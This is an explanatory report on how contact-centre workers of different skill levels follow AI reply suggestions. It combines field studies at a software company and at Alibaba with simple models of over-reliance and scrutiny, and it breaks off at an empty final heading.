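# How frontline workers of different skill levels adopt AI recommendations

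## The work, the AI suggestions and how adherence is measured

Frontline workers are employees who deal directly with customers, such as contact centre staff, shop assistants and sales representatives. Many now use a suggestion tool, which is AI software that proposes a reply or an action and lets the worker decide whether to use it. Adherence is the share of those suggestions that a worker follows. Whether high adherence is good depends on how the suggestions compare with the worker's own judgment. A beginner may do best by following nearly every suggestion, but skilled workers who do the same may serve customers worse than they did without the tool.

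Much of the field evidence comes from customer support by text chat, where the software logs every message. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 support workers at a large American software company that introduced a suggestion tool in 2020 and 2021. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in early 2024 with 5,940 workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba.

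### A support chat

A customer who wants a refund on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, first talks to a chatbot. If the chatbot cannot resolve the request, an algorithm passes the chat to a human worker, called an agent, who handles about 2.7 chats at once on average. A sidebar shows the agent the customer's orders and a searchable library of standard replies. The chat lasts just under eight minutes, with a dozen or so messages from each side, and the agent spends about three of those minutes on other chats.

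The suggestion tool adds a box that only the worker can see. It holds two lines, one with the customer's problem and one with a proposed next step, such as speeding up a stalled exchange. The worker can send a line with one click, copy and edit it first, or ignore it and type a reply. Alibaba's operating procedures determine what the worker may offer the customer, and the tool did not change them.

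Chats at the software company take longer, about 40 minutes each. The customers are small-business owners in the United States, and half of the chats concern payroll, taxes or account access. Workers spend much of the time finding out what is wrong. The tool there suggests replies and links to the company's technical documents. It makes no suggestion when it has too little training data, and on an ordinary day 30 to 40% of chats get none. Workers earn an hourly wage plus bonuses, usually based on chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Managers estimate that bonuses make up 20 to 40% of take-home pay, which gives workers some reason to accept an adequate suggested reply rather than spend two minutes writing a better one.

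### How the tool learns what to suggest

Both tools use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Fine-tuning adapts such a model to one job by training it further on examples from that job. The software company's supplier fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT on past support conversations. Each conversation had labels for outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and for whether the company considered that worker a top performer. Further training favoured replies that showed empathy or supplied the right document, and discouraged unprofessional language.

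In this way a model can learn habits that nobody has written down as rules. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best support workers ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The model also learns stock phrases ("Happy to help you get this fixed asap") because they appeared in chats that went well, whether or not they contributed to the success.

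So a suggestion is roughly what a good worker tended to write in similar past chats. Weak or new workers can learn from it, but the workers whose chats supplied the examples see something closer to their own habits, mixed with those of their colleagues. Alibaba built its tool on its own Qwen models and trained it on service chats, order details and customer information. Ni and colleagues don't mention giving top performers' chats extra weight, so this argument may apply less strongly to Alibaba's tool.

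### Customer service in late 2026

The software company's tool dates from 2020 and Alibaba's from 2023, and language models have improved a lot since. Many companies now let AI agents, software that deals with customers directly, handle whole conversations. Salesforce, which sells such software, says its own agent resolves 63% of the questions on its help site and that customers are about as satisfied with it as with human staff. According to Customer Experience Dive, Salesforce cut its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000.

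Cuts on that scale are not typical. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had reduced staffing because of AI. Gartner (2026), apparently reporting on the same survey, found that 31% had made or planned layoffs up to early 2027, while 85% were adding tasks to the frontline job. The payments company Klarna automated heavily and then partly reversed that change. Its chief executive conceded in 2025 that focusing too much on cost had produced "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) described a mixed model, with AI handling routine contacts and people handling complex or sensitive ones.

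The tools that workers still use themselves can do more than draft text. Issuing a discount code once took a L'Oréal adviser about 15 screens and ten minutes, but now the adviser types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). However, Knight's *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* (2026) reports that AI use is widespread but that few firms link their systems well enough to resolve a case from end to end.

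For these reasons, the older adherence figures are a limited guide to adherence today. Workers have more reason to follow better suggestions. But where AI agents handle the easy contacts, the chats that still reach a person are harder, and a worker's own judgment may matter more in them. Which effect is larger is unclear and probably differs by company.

### What counts as a good result

Handling time is the time from the start of a chat to its end. It is easy to record but can be misread, because it includes time the worker spends typing to other customers. A worker can therefore have long chats and still finish many of them. Chats per hour corrects for this, but neither figure measures whether customers' problems were solved.

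Resolutions per hour, the main measure at the software company, is the number of customer problems a worker solves in an hour. It equals chats per hour times the share of chats that end in a solution, so about 2.6 chats at 82% gives 2.1. (The paper's appendix describes a division, but only a product fits the averages it reports.) The measure can therefore rise when a worker gets faster but solves a smaller share of chats. For example, a worker who handles 2.0 chats an hour and solves 90% of them has 1.8 resolutions per hour. If that worker speeds up to 2.4 chats but solves only 80%, resolutions rise to 1.92 per hour, while the number of customers who leave without a solution rises from 0.2 to 0.48 per hour.

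A second weakness is that nobody can check whether the problem was solved in a particular chat where a worker followed a suggestion. The company uses an algorithm to judge this from the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts, but it keeps only one score per worker per month.

Customer ratings measure how customers felt about the service. Alibaba invites customers to give one to five stars when the chat closes, and about 15% of chats receive a rating. Before the trial, the average rating was 3.46, and 35% of ratings were one or two stars. The software company surveys a random selection of customers and computes a net promoter score, the percentage who would recommend the worker minus the percentage who would not. Neither score includes most customers. A customer who rates a chat as it closes may also not yet know whether a promised refund will arrive.

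A retrial occurs when a customer returns with the same problem within a set time, which is three days at Alibaba. Of the measures, it comes closest to showing whether the worker fixed the problem. However, it misses customers who give up and refunds that fail on the fourth day. It also counts customers who come back because a seller is slow, which no reply could have prevented. At Alibaba, 38% of chats led to a retrial, a rate so high that much of it must be outside the worker's control.

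### Skill and length of service

Both studies define skill as performance before the AI was introduced. They rank workers by it and divide them into five equal groups, or skill quintiles, from Q1 (lowest) to Q5 (highest). Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank each worker every month against others with the same employer on handling time, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, then average the ranks over three months. Ni and colleagues use the average customer rating over the four weeks before the trial, and report that other measures such as speed give similar results. Speed therefore counts directly towards a worker's quintile at the software company but not at Alibaba.

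Any ranking of this kind reflects luck as well as skill. Alibaba's customers left roughly 217,000 ratings in those four weeks, or about 37 per worker. Single ratings vary a great deal (the standard deviation is 1.8 stars), so an average of 37 can easily be off by 0.3 stars through chance alone. Some workers in Q5 had a lucky month and will score lower in the next one with no change in skill, and some in Q1 will score higher. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this regression to the mean looks exactly like the effect of a tool that helps weak workers and harms strong ones. A randomized control group corrects for it because its workers' scores drift in the same way without the tool.

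Length of service is different from skill, although people often use "experienced" and "skilled" interchangeably. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of staff leave each year, and the software company regards anyone with more than six months in the job as very experienced. A gifted recruit can reach Q5 in the third month, while a veteran can be in Q1. Length of service and skill could also affect adherence for different reasons. Long-serving workers have settled routines, good or bad, that a suggestion interrupts, whereas skilled workers more often have a better reply of their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold length of service constant when they compare skill groups, and hold skill constant when they compare lengths of service. Ni and colleagues studied only workers with less than a year in the job, about four months on average, so the top performers in their trial are the best of a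 junior group.

### What an adherence figure counts

The two studies report adherence rates that look comparable and are not.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as use | Copying a suggestion, or typing something very similar | Sending a suggestion unchanged, or copying and editing it |
| Counted as a share of | Suggestions | Chats |
| Average | 38% (35% in one passage) | 28.7% averaged over workers and days; 21.5% of all chats |

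If the tool makes ten suggestions during a chat and the worker uses only the greeting, adherence in that chat is 10% by the software company's method. Alibaba's method counts the chat as one in which the worker used the AI, just as if the worker had sent all ten suggestions. Alibaba's lower figure is therefore not evidence that its workers were more sceptical. To convert one rate into the other, a researcher would need the number of suggestions in each chat. Alibaba's own two averages also differ, because the first gives a quiet day as much weight as a busy one.

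Neither count measures influence very well. At the software company, a worker who would have typed "Happy to help" anyway is recorded as adhering. A worker who reads the suggested diagnosis, sees that it is right and explains it in their own words may be recorded as ignoring it. After some months, workers may also have learned the tool's phrasing and type it unprompted, which raises recorded adherence even though they defer to the tool no more than before.

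The largest gap is that neither study observes scrutiny, the worker's own check of whether a suggestion is right before using it. The records don't distinguish a click after careful reading from a reflexive one. Editing suggests that the worker at least read the text, but workers at Alibaba edited suggestions in only about 4% of chats and sent them unchanged in 17%. Ni and colleagues have decision times for some chats, which average between six and eight seconds in every quintile, but workers could have spent that time checking the suggestion or looking at another customer's window.

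### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means following advice when one's own judgment would have been better, and under-reliance means rejecting advice when it would have been better. The same worker can do both in a single shift. The distinction goes back to research on automation in the 1990s, when the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of machines. Warranted trust lies between over-reliance and under-reliance, and means following advice as often as is justified by its quality relative to one's own judgment.

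Automation bias and algorithm aversion push people toward relying on algorithms too much or too little. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work that included pilots who missed problems their instruments had not flagged and acted on false alarms. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even where it outperforms people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human forecaster with a worse record. Ni and colleagues cite later work by the same three researchers in which aversion eased once people could adjust the algorithm's output, and the edit option in both chat tools lets workers do this.

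To call a single decision over-reliance, an observer would have to know what the worker would have written without the tool and whether that reply would have served the customer better. A live chat doesn't show either, because the customer receives only one reply.

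## Theory: when following advice is right, and what rising adherence can mean

A simple model can include how well the worker would have done alone, which chat logs don't show. This is enough to explain why the same rise in adherence can be a good sign in one team and a bad sign in another.

### A model of a single suggestion

Let q be the probability that a suggestion is right and s the probability that the worker's own reply would be right. The worker reads the suggestion and rejects it with probability d if it is wrong and f if it is right. After any rejection, the worker writes their own reply. Good scrutiny means a high d and a low f.

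Adherence adds up the right suggestions that the worker accepts and the wrong ones that get through:

adherence = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)

Accuracy, the share of replies that are right, adds up the accepted right suggestions and the rejections after which the worker's own reply is right:

accuracy = q(1 − f) + [qf + (1 − q)d]s

The model treats a reply as either right or wrong, which suits a reply about a refund rule better than the tone of an apology. It also assumes that the worker's own chance of being right is s in every chat, whether or not the tool is right in that chat.

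Suppose an expert with s = 0.90 uses a tool with q = 0.80, and that d = 0.70 and f = 0.05. Out of 100 suggestions, 80 are right, and the expert accepts 76 of them. Of the 20 wrong ones, the expert rejects 14 and accepts 6. So the expert follows 82 suggestions and writes the other 18 replies, about 16 of them right. Accuracy is 92.2%, a little better than the expert's 90% without the tool.

Now suppose adherence rises to 92%. The supplier may have improved the tool to q = 0.95 while the expert checks as carefully as before, in which case accuracy rises to 97.7%. Or the tool may be the same and the expert may have stopped reading closely, so that d has fallen to 0.32 and f to 0.02. Accuracy then falls to 85.6%, which is worse than having no tool. A manager who looks only at adherence can't tell which has happened.

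The tool helps as long as the suggestions a worker accepts are right more often than the worker is alone. The careful expert accepts 82 suggestions, of which 76 (93%) are right, while 85% of those the careless expert accepts are right. With f at 0.05, this expert has to catch 58% of the wrong suggestions to do as well as without the tool.

### Why skill changes the answer

A novice with s = 0.65 has much more to gain. The novice would reach 87.7% accuracy with the careful expert's d and f, and 83.6% with the careless expert's. But someone who gets about a third of replies wrong probably can't spot 70% of wrong suggestions. Values of d = 0.30 and f = 0.15 seem more realistic. They give the same 82% adherence as the careful expert's, but an accuracy of only 79.7%, slightly below the 80% this novice would get by following every suggestion.

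| Worker and change | q | d | f | Adherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (90% alone), at the start | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 82% | 92.2% |
| Expert, better tool | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 92% | 97.7% |
| Expert, less scrutiny | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 92% | 85.6% |
| Novice (65% alone), at the start | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 82% | 79.7% |
| Novice, better tool | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 84% | 91.0% |
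| Novice, less scrutiny | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 92% | 80.4% |

Checking suggestions beats following them all only if the worker fixes wrong suggestions more often than they replace right ones with mistakes, which means (1 − q)ds must be greater than qf(1 − s). Per 100 suggestions, the expert initially fixes 12.6 and spoils 0.4, while the novice fixes 3.9 and spoils 4.2. A drop in scrutiny that raises adherence from 82% to 92% therefore lowers the expert's accuracy by 6.6 points and raises the novice's by 0.7. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates, but the direction of the effects doesn't depend on the exact values. Where the tool is better than the worker and the worker is a poor judge of it, following more of its suggestions is warranted trust.

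### When the worker and the tool make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the tool's errors and the worker's are independent, which may well be false. A tool trained on past chats can make the same mistakes as the workers, and an unusual request is hard for both. To allow for this, s can be split into the worker's accuracy after rejecting a right suggestion (s₁) and after rejecting a wrong one (s₂). Overall accuracy then becomes q(1 − f) + qf·s₁ + (1 − q)d·s₂.

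Suppose the expert alone is still right in 90% of chats overall, but in only 60% of those where the tool is wrong and 97.5% of the rest. With the same q, d and f as at the start, adherence is still 82%, but accuracy falls from 92.2% to 88.3%. That is below the expert's 90% without the tool, so the tool does harm even though the expert checks carefully, because when the expert catches an error, their own answer is often wrong too.

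The dependence can also help. A worker often notices that a suggestion is wrong because they know the right answer, and then s₂ is higher than s. Which effect is larger probably varies with the type of question. How much a skilled worker should rely on the tool therefore depends both on its average accuracy and on whether it fails on the questions that the worker finds easy.

### How much an adherence rate can tell

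Even when a tool's accuracy is known, the same adherence rate can lead to very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their decisions are all correct if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but just 33.3% are correct if they override it only when it is right.

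Adherence is hard to interpret partly because it includes agreement. In 68 of the 82 suggestions the expert follows at the start, the expert and the tool would both have given the right reply, so following the suggestion changes nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagree. In the example, leaving out the rare chats where both are wrong, the expert and the tool disagree 26 times in 100. The careful expert goes with the tool in 13 of those cases and the careless one in 20. So a rise in adherence from 82% to 92% reflects a larger rise in reliance, from 50% to 77%.

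Reliance in this stricter sense also rises when the tool improves (to 74% in the example), so it can't distinguish the two explanations either. Guo and colleagues also split the loss in performance into two parts, one from following too many or too few suggestions and the other from following the wrong ones. A simplified version of this split works for the careless expert. An all-knowing judge would follow only the 80 right suggestions and reach 98%. If the same judge had to follow 92, they would have to send 12 wrong ones and could reach at most 87.2%. The expert's 85.6% is 1.6 points below that, so nearly all of the loss comes from accepting too many suggestions. The careful expert loses more by misjudging which suggestions to reject (4 points) than by accepting too many (1.8).

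This distinction affects what a company should do. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how often the AI is right may need figures on its accuracy. People who know its accuracy but still choose badly may need better incentives, or a design that makes them stop and think. *Appropriate reliance*, the usual term in this literature for warranted trust, requires telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, warns that people can perform well without doing so, by accepting everything an accurate system recommends.

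### The time cost of checking

So far we have assumed that checking takes no time. If each check takes 20 seconds, the expert's checks at q = 0.80 add 12.2 right replies per 100 compared with following everything, so each extra right reply takes a little under three minutes of checking. At q = 0.95 the checks add only 2.7 right replies per 100, and each one takes about twelve and a half minutes, which is longer than a typical Alibaba chat. The novice's checks at q = 0.80 also take 20 seconds each but add no right replies.

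A decline in scrutiny is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Twelve minutes is a long time to spend catching a clumsy greeting, but it is well worth spending to catch a wrong payroll tax figure. A sensible worker with a good tool would check fewer suggestions, choosing those where an error would do the most harm.

The worker spends time checking the AI's recommendation, but the customer bears most of the harm from a mistake. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people kept over-relying on AI even when it explained its predictions. That work attributed the over-reliance more to strategic choice than to bias, since people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting. If so, telling workers to be more careful will do little unless checking also becomes easier or mistakes have greater consequences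 for them.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, turns the same idea into a model of who checks and when. A person starts with what they have heard about the tool's reliability, ρ₀, and revises it as they see results:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here m is the number of suggestions that proved right out of n, and κ is how many observations the initial claim is worth to this person. Someone who hears that a tool is right 80% of the time, weights that claim as 20 observations and then sees 95 right suggestions out of 100 will put the tool's reliability at 92.5%. In Trattner's model, people are less likely to check a suggestion the more reliable they think the tool is and the more effort checking takes, and more likely to check the more they trust their own ability. If confidence follows skill, which it does only loosely, experts should check more than novices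 but still check less over time.

Trattner has simulated this model but not yet tested it on people. The model also assumes that people get a correct explanation after every judgment and so always find out whether the tool was right, which support workers usually don't.

### Why a worker may never learn whether the tool is better

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) studied what happens when that feedback is incomplete. In their model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of cases, such as a doctor who decides on biopsies with a program's advice. The doctor doesn't know whether the program is better or worse than they are, and revises their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. But they revise it only after doing a biopsy, because only a biopsy shows whether the patient needed one. De Véricourt and Gurkan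 call this verification bias.

What the doctor learns then depends on how much they already trust the program. A doctor with little trust follows their own judgment and does a biopsy whenever they suspect disease, so they can check the program's advice against the result whether or not it recommended the biopsy. On average, this evidence points towards the truth. A doctor with a lot of trust does a biopsy only when the program recommends one. They see which of those recommendations were correct and which were false alarms, but never find out which all-clears were correct and which missed a case.

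Suppose the program is better than the doctor and the disease is rare. While the doctor trusts the program, they see more and more false alarms and give it no credit for the many correct all-clears that make it better. Their trust falls until they go back to their own judgment. The comparison then favours the program, so their trust recovers and the cycle repeats. The doctor never works out which is better, and keeps overruling a program they should follow.

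Now suppose the program is worse than the doctor and the disease is common. Most of the biopsies it recommends find something, and nobody sees the patients wrongly sent home on its advice. If a lucky early run leads the doctor to trust the program, later evidence tends to confirm that trust. With some probability, the doctor ends up permanently and wrongly convinced that the program is better.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the thresholds for both outcomes. Suppose the better program flags 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 10% of those who don't, while the worse one flags 70% and 20%. The endless hesitation over the better program then occurs if fewer than about 23% of patients need a biopsy, and false conviction about the worse one becomes possible if more than about 44% do.

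In the model, both failures disappear if the doctor sees the outcome of every case, or if the doctor draws the right inferences from cases without a biopsy by noting how often the program agrees with their own view. A doctor who mistrusts the program and gives its errors extra weight has some protection against a bad program, but may also reject a good one permanently.

Feedback in support chats is selective in a similar way to feedback from biopsies. Workers see how customers react to the suggestions they send, but never learn how the ones they rejected would have gone. And when a reply fails three days later, the customer may return to a different worker. So rising adherence doesn't prove that workers have learned that the tool is good, and repeated rejections by skilled workers don't prove algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from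 the researchers' own business school, makes the second point about overriding in general. If the model is roughly right, a company could speed up learning by telling workers how suggestions turned out, including ones they rejected but a colleague used in a similar chat.

### Advice and limited attention

The doctor in that model forms their own judgment without effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) examines what happens when forming a judgment takes attention. It uses rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people decide how closely to look at the evidence by weighing what they would learn against the mental effort. The machine provides information that is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and taking it in requires no effort.

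They prove that the machine always improves overall accuracy. Yet it can make particular errors, such as false positives, more common, because the person starts from the machine's information and looks less hard at some cases. The machine can also lead people to put in more effort. For example, a worker who thinks 95% of refund claims are genuine may approve them without reading the order history. If the tool gives a reason for doubt and the worker's estimate drops to 60%, reading it becomes worth the effort.

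The reassuring part of the theorem covers only decisions with two possible states of the world and two possible actions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, extend this result to any number of actions, but they also prove that with three or more states advice can make decisions worse. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of being low-risk, a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful, and a 10% chance of being severely ill. Without advice, the doctor pays for tests before deciding. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests, even though they would have improved the decision. With four or more states, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most.

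The doctor in this model knows how good the advice is, reasons correctly and stops looking when further looking no longer seems worth the effort, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or bias. Decision quality falls because Chen and colleagues measure it without counting the effort the doctor saves, and a customer would judge it the same way. They also show that wherever advice can do harm, making it gradually more informative can first lower decision quality and then raise it. A support problem such as a failed payroll run usually has more than two possible causes, so this warning seems to fit support work better than the original guarantee. These are all possibility results, so they don't establish how often real tools do harm.

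### Six reasons why adherence may rise

In a real workplace, adherence can rise for at least six reasons. Only some of them involve warranted trust, and each produces different evidence.

| Explanation | What changes | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Learned usefulness | The worker gets better at telling when the tool is right | With the same version of the tool, the worker follows more right suggestions but no more wrong ones |
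| A better tool | q rises | Adherence jumps on the date of an update, among new and long-standing users alike |
| Saved effort | d falls because checking takes time | The worker follows more wrong suggestions in busy hours and fewer in quiet ones |
| Habit | d falls with repetition | The worker goes on accepting wrong suggestions when there is plenty of time to check |
| Pressure from managers | Following pays off whether or not the suggestion is right | Adherence jumps when a team gets a usage target and drops when the target goes |
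| Departure of sceptics | The mix of workers | The average rises although no individual worker's rate does |

Of the possible reasons for rising adherence, the departure of sceptics is the easiest to underestimate. In a group of 100 workers, for example, if half follow 50% of suggestions and half follow 20%, the average is 35%. If 25 of the sceptics leave and the company replaces them with recruits who follow 50%, the average rises to 42.5% without anyone changing their mind. Turnover in contact centres is high enough that this could happen within months. Comparing each worker's adherence with their own past adherence rules out this explanation.

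Updates are also fairly easy to spot if the company keeps a record of them. If adherence rises after an update, the timing alone doesn't show that the new version's suggestions are better, since the update may also have brought a more convenient button. To check, people would have to grade old and new suggestions side by side without knowing which version produced them. q would also rise if the chats became easier, even if the software stayed the same.

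Learned usefulness is harder to identify because a worker may learn only that the tool is usually right and accept more of all its suggestions, including some wrong ones. Accuracy should still rise if the worker used to reject too many suggestions. So the fairest test measures both how accuracy changes and whether adherence falls again once the tool gets worse.

That second result is also evidence about habit, but only if the worker can see that the tool has become worse. Based on de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a worker might keep following a failing tool because they lack feedback, not from habit. A good test would therefore be to show workers some of the tool's errors and see whether they then check more. Trattner cites earlier research in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Workers who have seen the errors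 and have time to check, but still don't, are probably acting from habit.

Pressure to follow the tool may not change what workers think of it, so asking for their opinions privately helps to identify that pressure. Some workers will click on a suggestion to get credit for using it and then rewrite it. Pay and monitoring can also create pressure to follow the tool, even without an explicit target.

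Workers may follow more suggestions because they have learned that the suggestions are useful, or because following them saves effort or has become a habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong. They can ask experts to grade a sample, or plant errors in an exercise that doesn't affect real customers. Planting errors was possible in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters because the right answers were known.

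Accuracy alone can't show what rising adherence means, because several explanations can be true at once. Suppose the tool improves to q = 0.95 while the expert's scrutiny slips to d = 0.32 and f = 0.02. Adherence rises to 96.5%, and accuracy rises to 96.3%, up from the original 92.2%. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report something similar from an experiment with 290 people. Participants who received recommendations performed as well as those who used a different design, but they needed less evidence before deciding.

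Less careful checking leads to more mistakes when the tool fails. Suppose a tax rule changes and the tool, which learned from older chats, answers only half of the questions about it correctly. An expert who still checks as carefully as at the start gets 81% of those replies right. An expert who has become less careful gets 64% right, but would have got 90% right without the tool.

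## A rollout observed at a software company

Workers at the software company followed more of the tool's suggestions the longer they had it. The most skilled did so as quickly as everyone else, although the tool didn't raise the number of problems they solved per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, suggest that workers may have come to appreciate the tool, or that some may have begun to rely on it too much. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers between September 2019 and June 2021.

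### How the company introduced the tool

In August 2020 the company ran a pilot with about 50 workers and gave the tool to a random half of them. The main rollout followed, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. It was slow because each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session that only two of the supplier's employees could teach. The company had also paid for a limited number of licences, so once those ran out, a worker could get the tool only when somebody who had it left. In all, 1,636 workers had access at some point, and about 3,500 never did.

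Managers assigned workers to training sessions and tried to send members of the same team at different times, because customers would have faced long waits if a whole team had trained at once. The average share of a team with access to the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. During those months, some workers had the tool while teammates with the same job were still waiting for it.

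This staggered start lets researchers estimate what the tool did. They take the change in a worker's results after access and subtract the change over the same months among workers without access, a method called difference-in-differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a regression for this, which in words is:

resolutions per hour = worker's usual level + effect of the calendar month + effect of time in the job + β × access + chance

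Access is 1 in months when the worker has the tool and 0 otherwise. The worker's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, the calendar month for events such as tax season, and time in the job for ordinary learning. β is then the average effect of getting access to the tool, whether or not the worker uses it.

The estimate of β is 0.30 resolutions per hour, a gain of 15% on the average of 1.97 before access. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled 0.37 more of them per hour. The share of chats solved rose by 1.3 percentage points and the net promoter score fell by 0.1, both too little to distinguish from no change. (In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34%. Those older figures still circulate.)

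Managers chose who got the tool first, and the workers who got it were already faster. Before access they solved 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 among workers who never got it. Without adjustments for each worker's usual level and time in the job, the estimated gain is 0.47 problems an hour, so more than a third of that figure reflects who got the tool and when. The adjustments would not correct for managers picking workers who were about to improve anyway. Chat length shows little sign of this, since it stayed within a minute of its usual level in the ten weeks before access and then fell by four minutes in the first week.

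Two further checks also show gains. The 22 pilot workers with the tool gained 0.20 resolutions per hour compared with everyone who didn't yet have access. The researchers had to use this comparison because they don't know which workers were in the pilot's control group. In the second check, they used the date each team first got the tool to predict when its workers would get it, which keeps favouritism within teams from biasing the estimate. This raises the estimated gain to 0.55 resolutions per hour.

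That estimate is higher mainly because the share of chats solved now rises by 7.4 points instead of 1.3. If busier workers count for more in the average, the rise is only 0.3 points. The choice of method hardly changes the estimates for chat length, but it clearly changes those for quality. This matters for the best workers, because the evidence that the tool harmed their work consists of small changes in quality.

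### Gains by skill and length of service

| Skill before access | Extra resolutions per hour | Time in the job at access | Extra resolutions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (lowest) | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Q2 | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Q3 | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Q4 | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Q5 (highest) | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

Workers in the lowest skill quintile (Q1) gained 36%. Gains in the three middle quintiles were similar, but the gain in the highest quintile (Q5) was close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for Q5 is about −0.11 to +0.14, so a modest gain or loss is possible. The gain also dropped among the longest-serving workers, even with skill held constant.

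The tool also helped new workers get good at the job faster. New workers began at about 1.8 resolutions per hour. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

The result for Q5 is near zero because these workers handled slightly more chats per hour but solved a slightly smaller share of them. Their customers also became a little less willing to recommend them. Both falls in quality are statistically significant, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues plot them without giving exact figures. Workers with more than a year in the job also had small falls in both measures.

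Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that advice may make good workers worse because reading suggestions distracts them, or because they send an adequate suggestion when that is quicker than thinking of a better reply. Good workers also have little to learn from suggestions modelled on chats like their own. A more mundane possibility is that serving an extra customer leaves less attention for each of the others, whether the worker or the AI writes the replies.

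The tool's value depends on the topic as well as the worker. It shortened chats by about 10% on payroll and account access, the two most common topics, by 14% on moderately rare topics, and by 11% on the rarest, where it had few examples to learn from. With a topic's overall frequency held constant, it shortened chats by nearly 15% on the topics workers had handled least and by 10% on those they knew best. A Q5 worker with an unfamiliar question about tax treaties may therefore be right to rely on the tool, while a Q1 worker who resets passwords all day may not need it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't report whether adherence varied by topic in this way.

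### Who followed the suggestions

Workers followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of their monthly rates ran from 23% to 50%. The spread was about as wide within teams as across the company, so team managers' enthusiasm or hostility can't explain most of the difference between workers.

To see whether adherence went with better results, the researchers divided workers into fifths by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. The least adherent fifth gained 0.21 resolutions per hour, or about 10%. The most adherent fifth gained 0.43, which the paper gives as close to 25%. That gain is 22% of the overall average of 1.97, so this group may have started from a lower level. The pattern is clear for chat length and chats per hour but noisier for the two quality measures.

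The least adherent workers might not have gained 25% if they had followed more suggestions. Workers chose how much to follow, and those who followed most may have had chats that suited the tool or may have been improving for other reasons. Even the 10% gain among the least adherent is hard to attribute to the suggestions they accepted, because the adherence rate doesn't count ideas they reworded or documents they found through the tool's links.

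Adherence to the AI's recommendations then rose. It started at 30% among workers with more than a year in the job and 37% among those with less than three months, but it rose faster among the longer-serving workers, and the two groups converged within five months. Adherence was similar among workers of low, medium and high skill from the start and rose at similar rates.

The paper's text is inconsistent on two of these points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report average adherence as both 35% and 38%. The 38% figure accompanies the chart of monthly rates, and they keep only that figure in a later version. The charts would also fit a rate of about 35% in the first month, so the 35% figure may describe the start of the period, though they don't say this.

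The other inconsistency concerns the third of workers who followed the fewest suggestions at first. They started below 20%, and by month five their rate had supposedly risen "by over 50%, to just over half of the time". Both can't be true, because a 50% increase on 20% gives 30%. A rise to roughly 30% is the better reading. An appendix chart of changes within individual workers has a scale of only 15 percentage points, which could fit a rise to about 30% but not to over 50%, and the later version omits the claim about half the time.

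The paper's appendix charts adherence month by month for three skill groups, and also charts changes within individual workers for the same groups. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) write that adherence was similar across skill levels, but then wrongly state that the study doesn't analyse adherence by skill group. They are right that it doesn't separate suggestions that workers copied unchanged from those they edited.

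The adherence charts divide workers into thirds by skill, while the productivity and quality results use fifths. The top third includes many workers from Q4, who gained a good deal from the tool. The paper therefore doesn't show how adherence changed among only the workers whose quality fell.

### Appreciation or over-reliance

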